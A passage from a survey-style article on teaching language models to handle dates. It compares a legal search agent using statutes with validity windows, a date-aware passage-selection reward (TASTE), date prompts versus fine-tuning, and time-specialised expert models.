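| Legal advice | 14.8 | 43.0 | 35.2 |
| Predicting the prison term | 9.4 | 20.3 | 13.3 |

Reciting an article is the task that tests dates most directly, and it also depends most on having the right text to copy. Without the recitation task, the agent averages 49.1, barely above the 48.4 of DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without search. That is still a good result for a small agent, but it isn't evidence of a general advantage in legal reasoning.

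The agent performed worst at predicting prison terms. The answer has to match the court's sentence exactly, so if the court imposed 12 months, a prediction of 11 months scores zero, the same as a prediction of ten years. This reward gives the agent little to learn from. The agent did better than the base model on case analysis but worse than several systems that had no search tools.

During training, the agent's dated searches rose from about 100 to more than 250 per measurement, although the reward didn't require them. The paper attributes the agent's lead over rival search agents in dated searches entirely to reinforcement learning. But the rivals had also trained on the same legal questions, and they had different tools, so the tools may explain part of the difference. A version without the statute collection finished training with an average reward of 0.47 instead of 0.56, but this comparison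 doesn't isolate the effect of the validity windows because the whole collection was missing.

The windows also don't always exclude the wrong law. In the published record of the wills case, the lookup tool returned a provision of the Civil Code alongside the old Inheritance Law, even though the search specified 2004. The agent correctly chose the Inheritance Law.

A reward that checks only the final answer can also pay for a lucky guess, as the German study showed. *TASTE* (2026) includes the date in the reward itself. It trains a system that selects passages for another model to read, and the reward for a set of passages S is

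R(S) = λ × R_qa(S) + η × R_time(S) + ξ × R_cov(S) − γ × Cost(S)

The first term rewards passages that help answer the question, the third rewards covering all parts of the answer, and the last penalises the cost of the selection. R_time is the average match between the passages and the question's date. For example, if the system picks three passages about blood tests for a case from March 2017 and two of them fit that date, R_time is 2/3, counting each match as 0 or 1. The Greek letters are weights the developer chooses.

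The date term doesn't measure whether a passage is true or relevant. A passage about fishing rights in March 2017 would raise R_time as much as one about blood tests, so the other terms have to exclude it. Annotators also have to mark which passages fit each question, and this takes more work than storing one final answer. But the reward can then distinguish a passage with the wrong date from one about the wrong subject.

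### Training compared with a date in the prompt

Writing "As of 2022" in the prompt needs no training at all, and it was a strong rival wherever researchers tested it. Zhao and colleagues compared it directly with fine-tuning:

| Llama-2-70B | Score for 2021 | Score for 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No date | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| Target year in the prompt | 25.9 | 27.4 |
| Fine-tuned to the target year | 29.2 | 27.9 |

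Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters gained half a point over the prompt for 2022 and 3.3 points for 2021. The prompts also contained five example questions with answers from the target year, which the researchers had selected because they worked well, so a date alone might do less well. However, a user can change the year in a prompt for each question, while the fine-tuned model is tuned to a single year.

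In the tests of *TiMoE*, the rival models received the date as part of the question. The two versions of TiMoE with a learned router beat models with three billion weights, such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, by about 3%. A question about 2024 uses all six of TiMoE's experts, a total of 2.9 billion weights, though Faro and colleagues stress that each expert is much smaller, with 480 million. More tellingly, TiMoE also beat a single model trained on the same text and given the date in the question, although that model did better on general tests.

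The methods also differ in how much work a new fact causes:

| Method | What a developer has to do when a fact changes |
|---|---|
| Date in the prompt | Change the date, and supply the new fact if the model hasn't learned it |
| Year in front of the training text | Continue training on a mix of old and new text |
| Fine-tuning to one year | Fine-tune again with answers for the new year |
| Separate experts | Train one more expert |
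| Predicted durations | Nothing at first, since confidence falls by itself |
| Search agent with dated statutes | Add the new version and close the old one's validity window |

A prompt can only bring out an answer that the model still gives under some wording. Adding a year may not be enough if training on undated labels has taught a model to refuse questions about former capitals, or if an edit has made it favor a new president over the old one. Models also differ in how they treat dates. In the Vietnamese tests, some reliably used a date at the start of a question but ignored one in the system prompt.

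Training with dates could reduce that second problem. Dhingra and colleagues put a date in the prompt with the prefix "year: 2014", and their model had seen such a prefix before every training text. Researchers could test whether this kind of training makes a current chat model better at using a date than an ordinary model given the same date in its question. The test would take fairly little compute, at least with small models, and the results would show when dated training is worth the effort.
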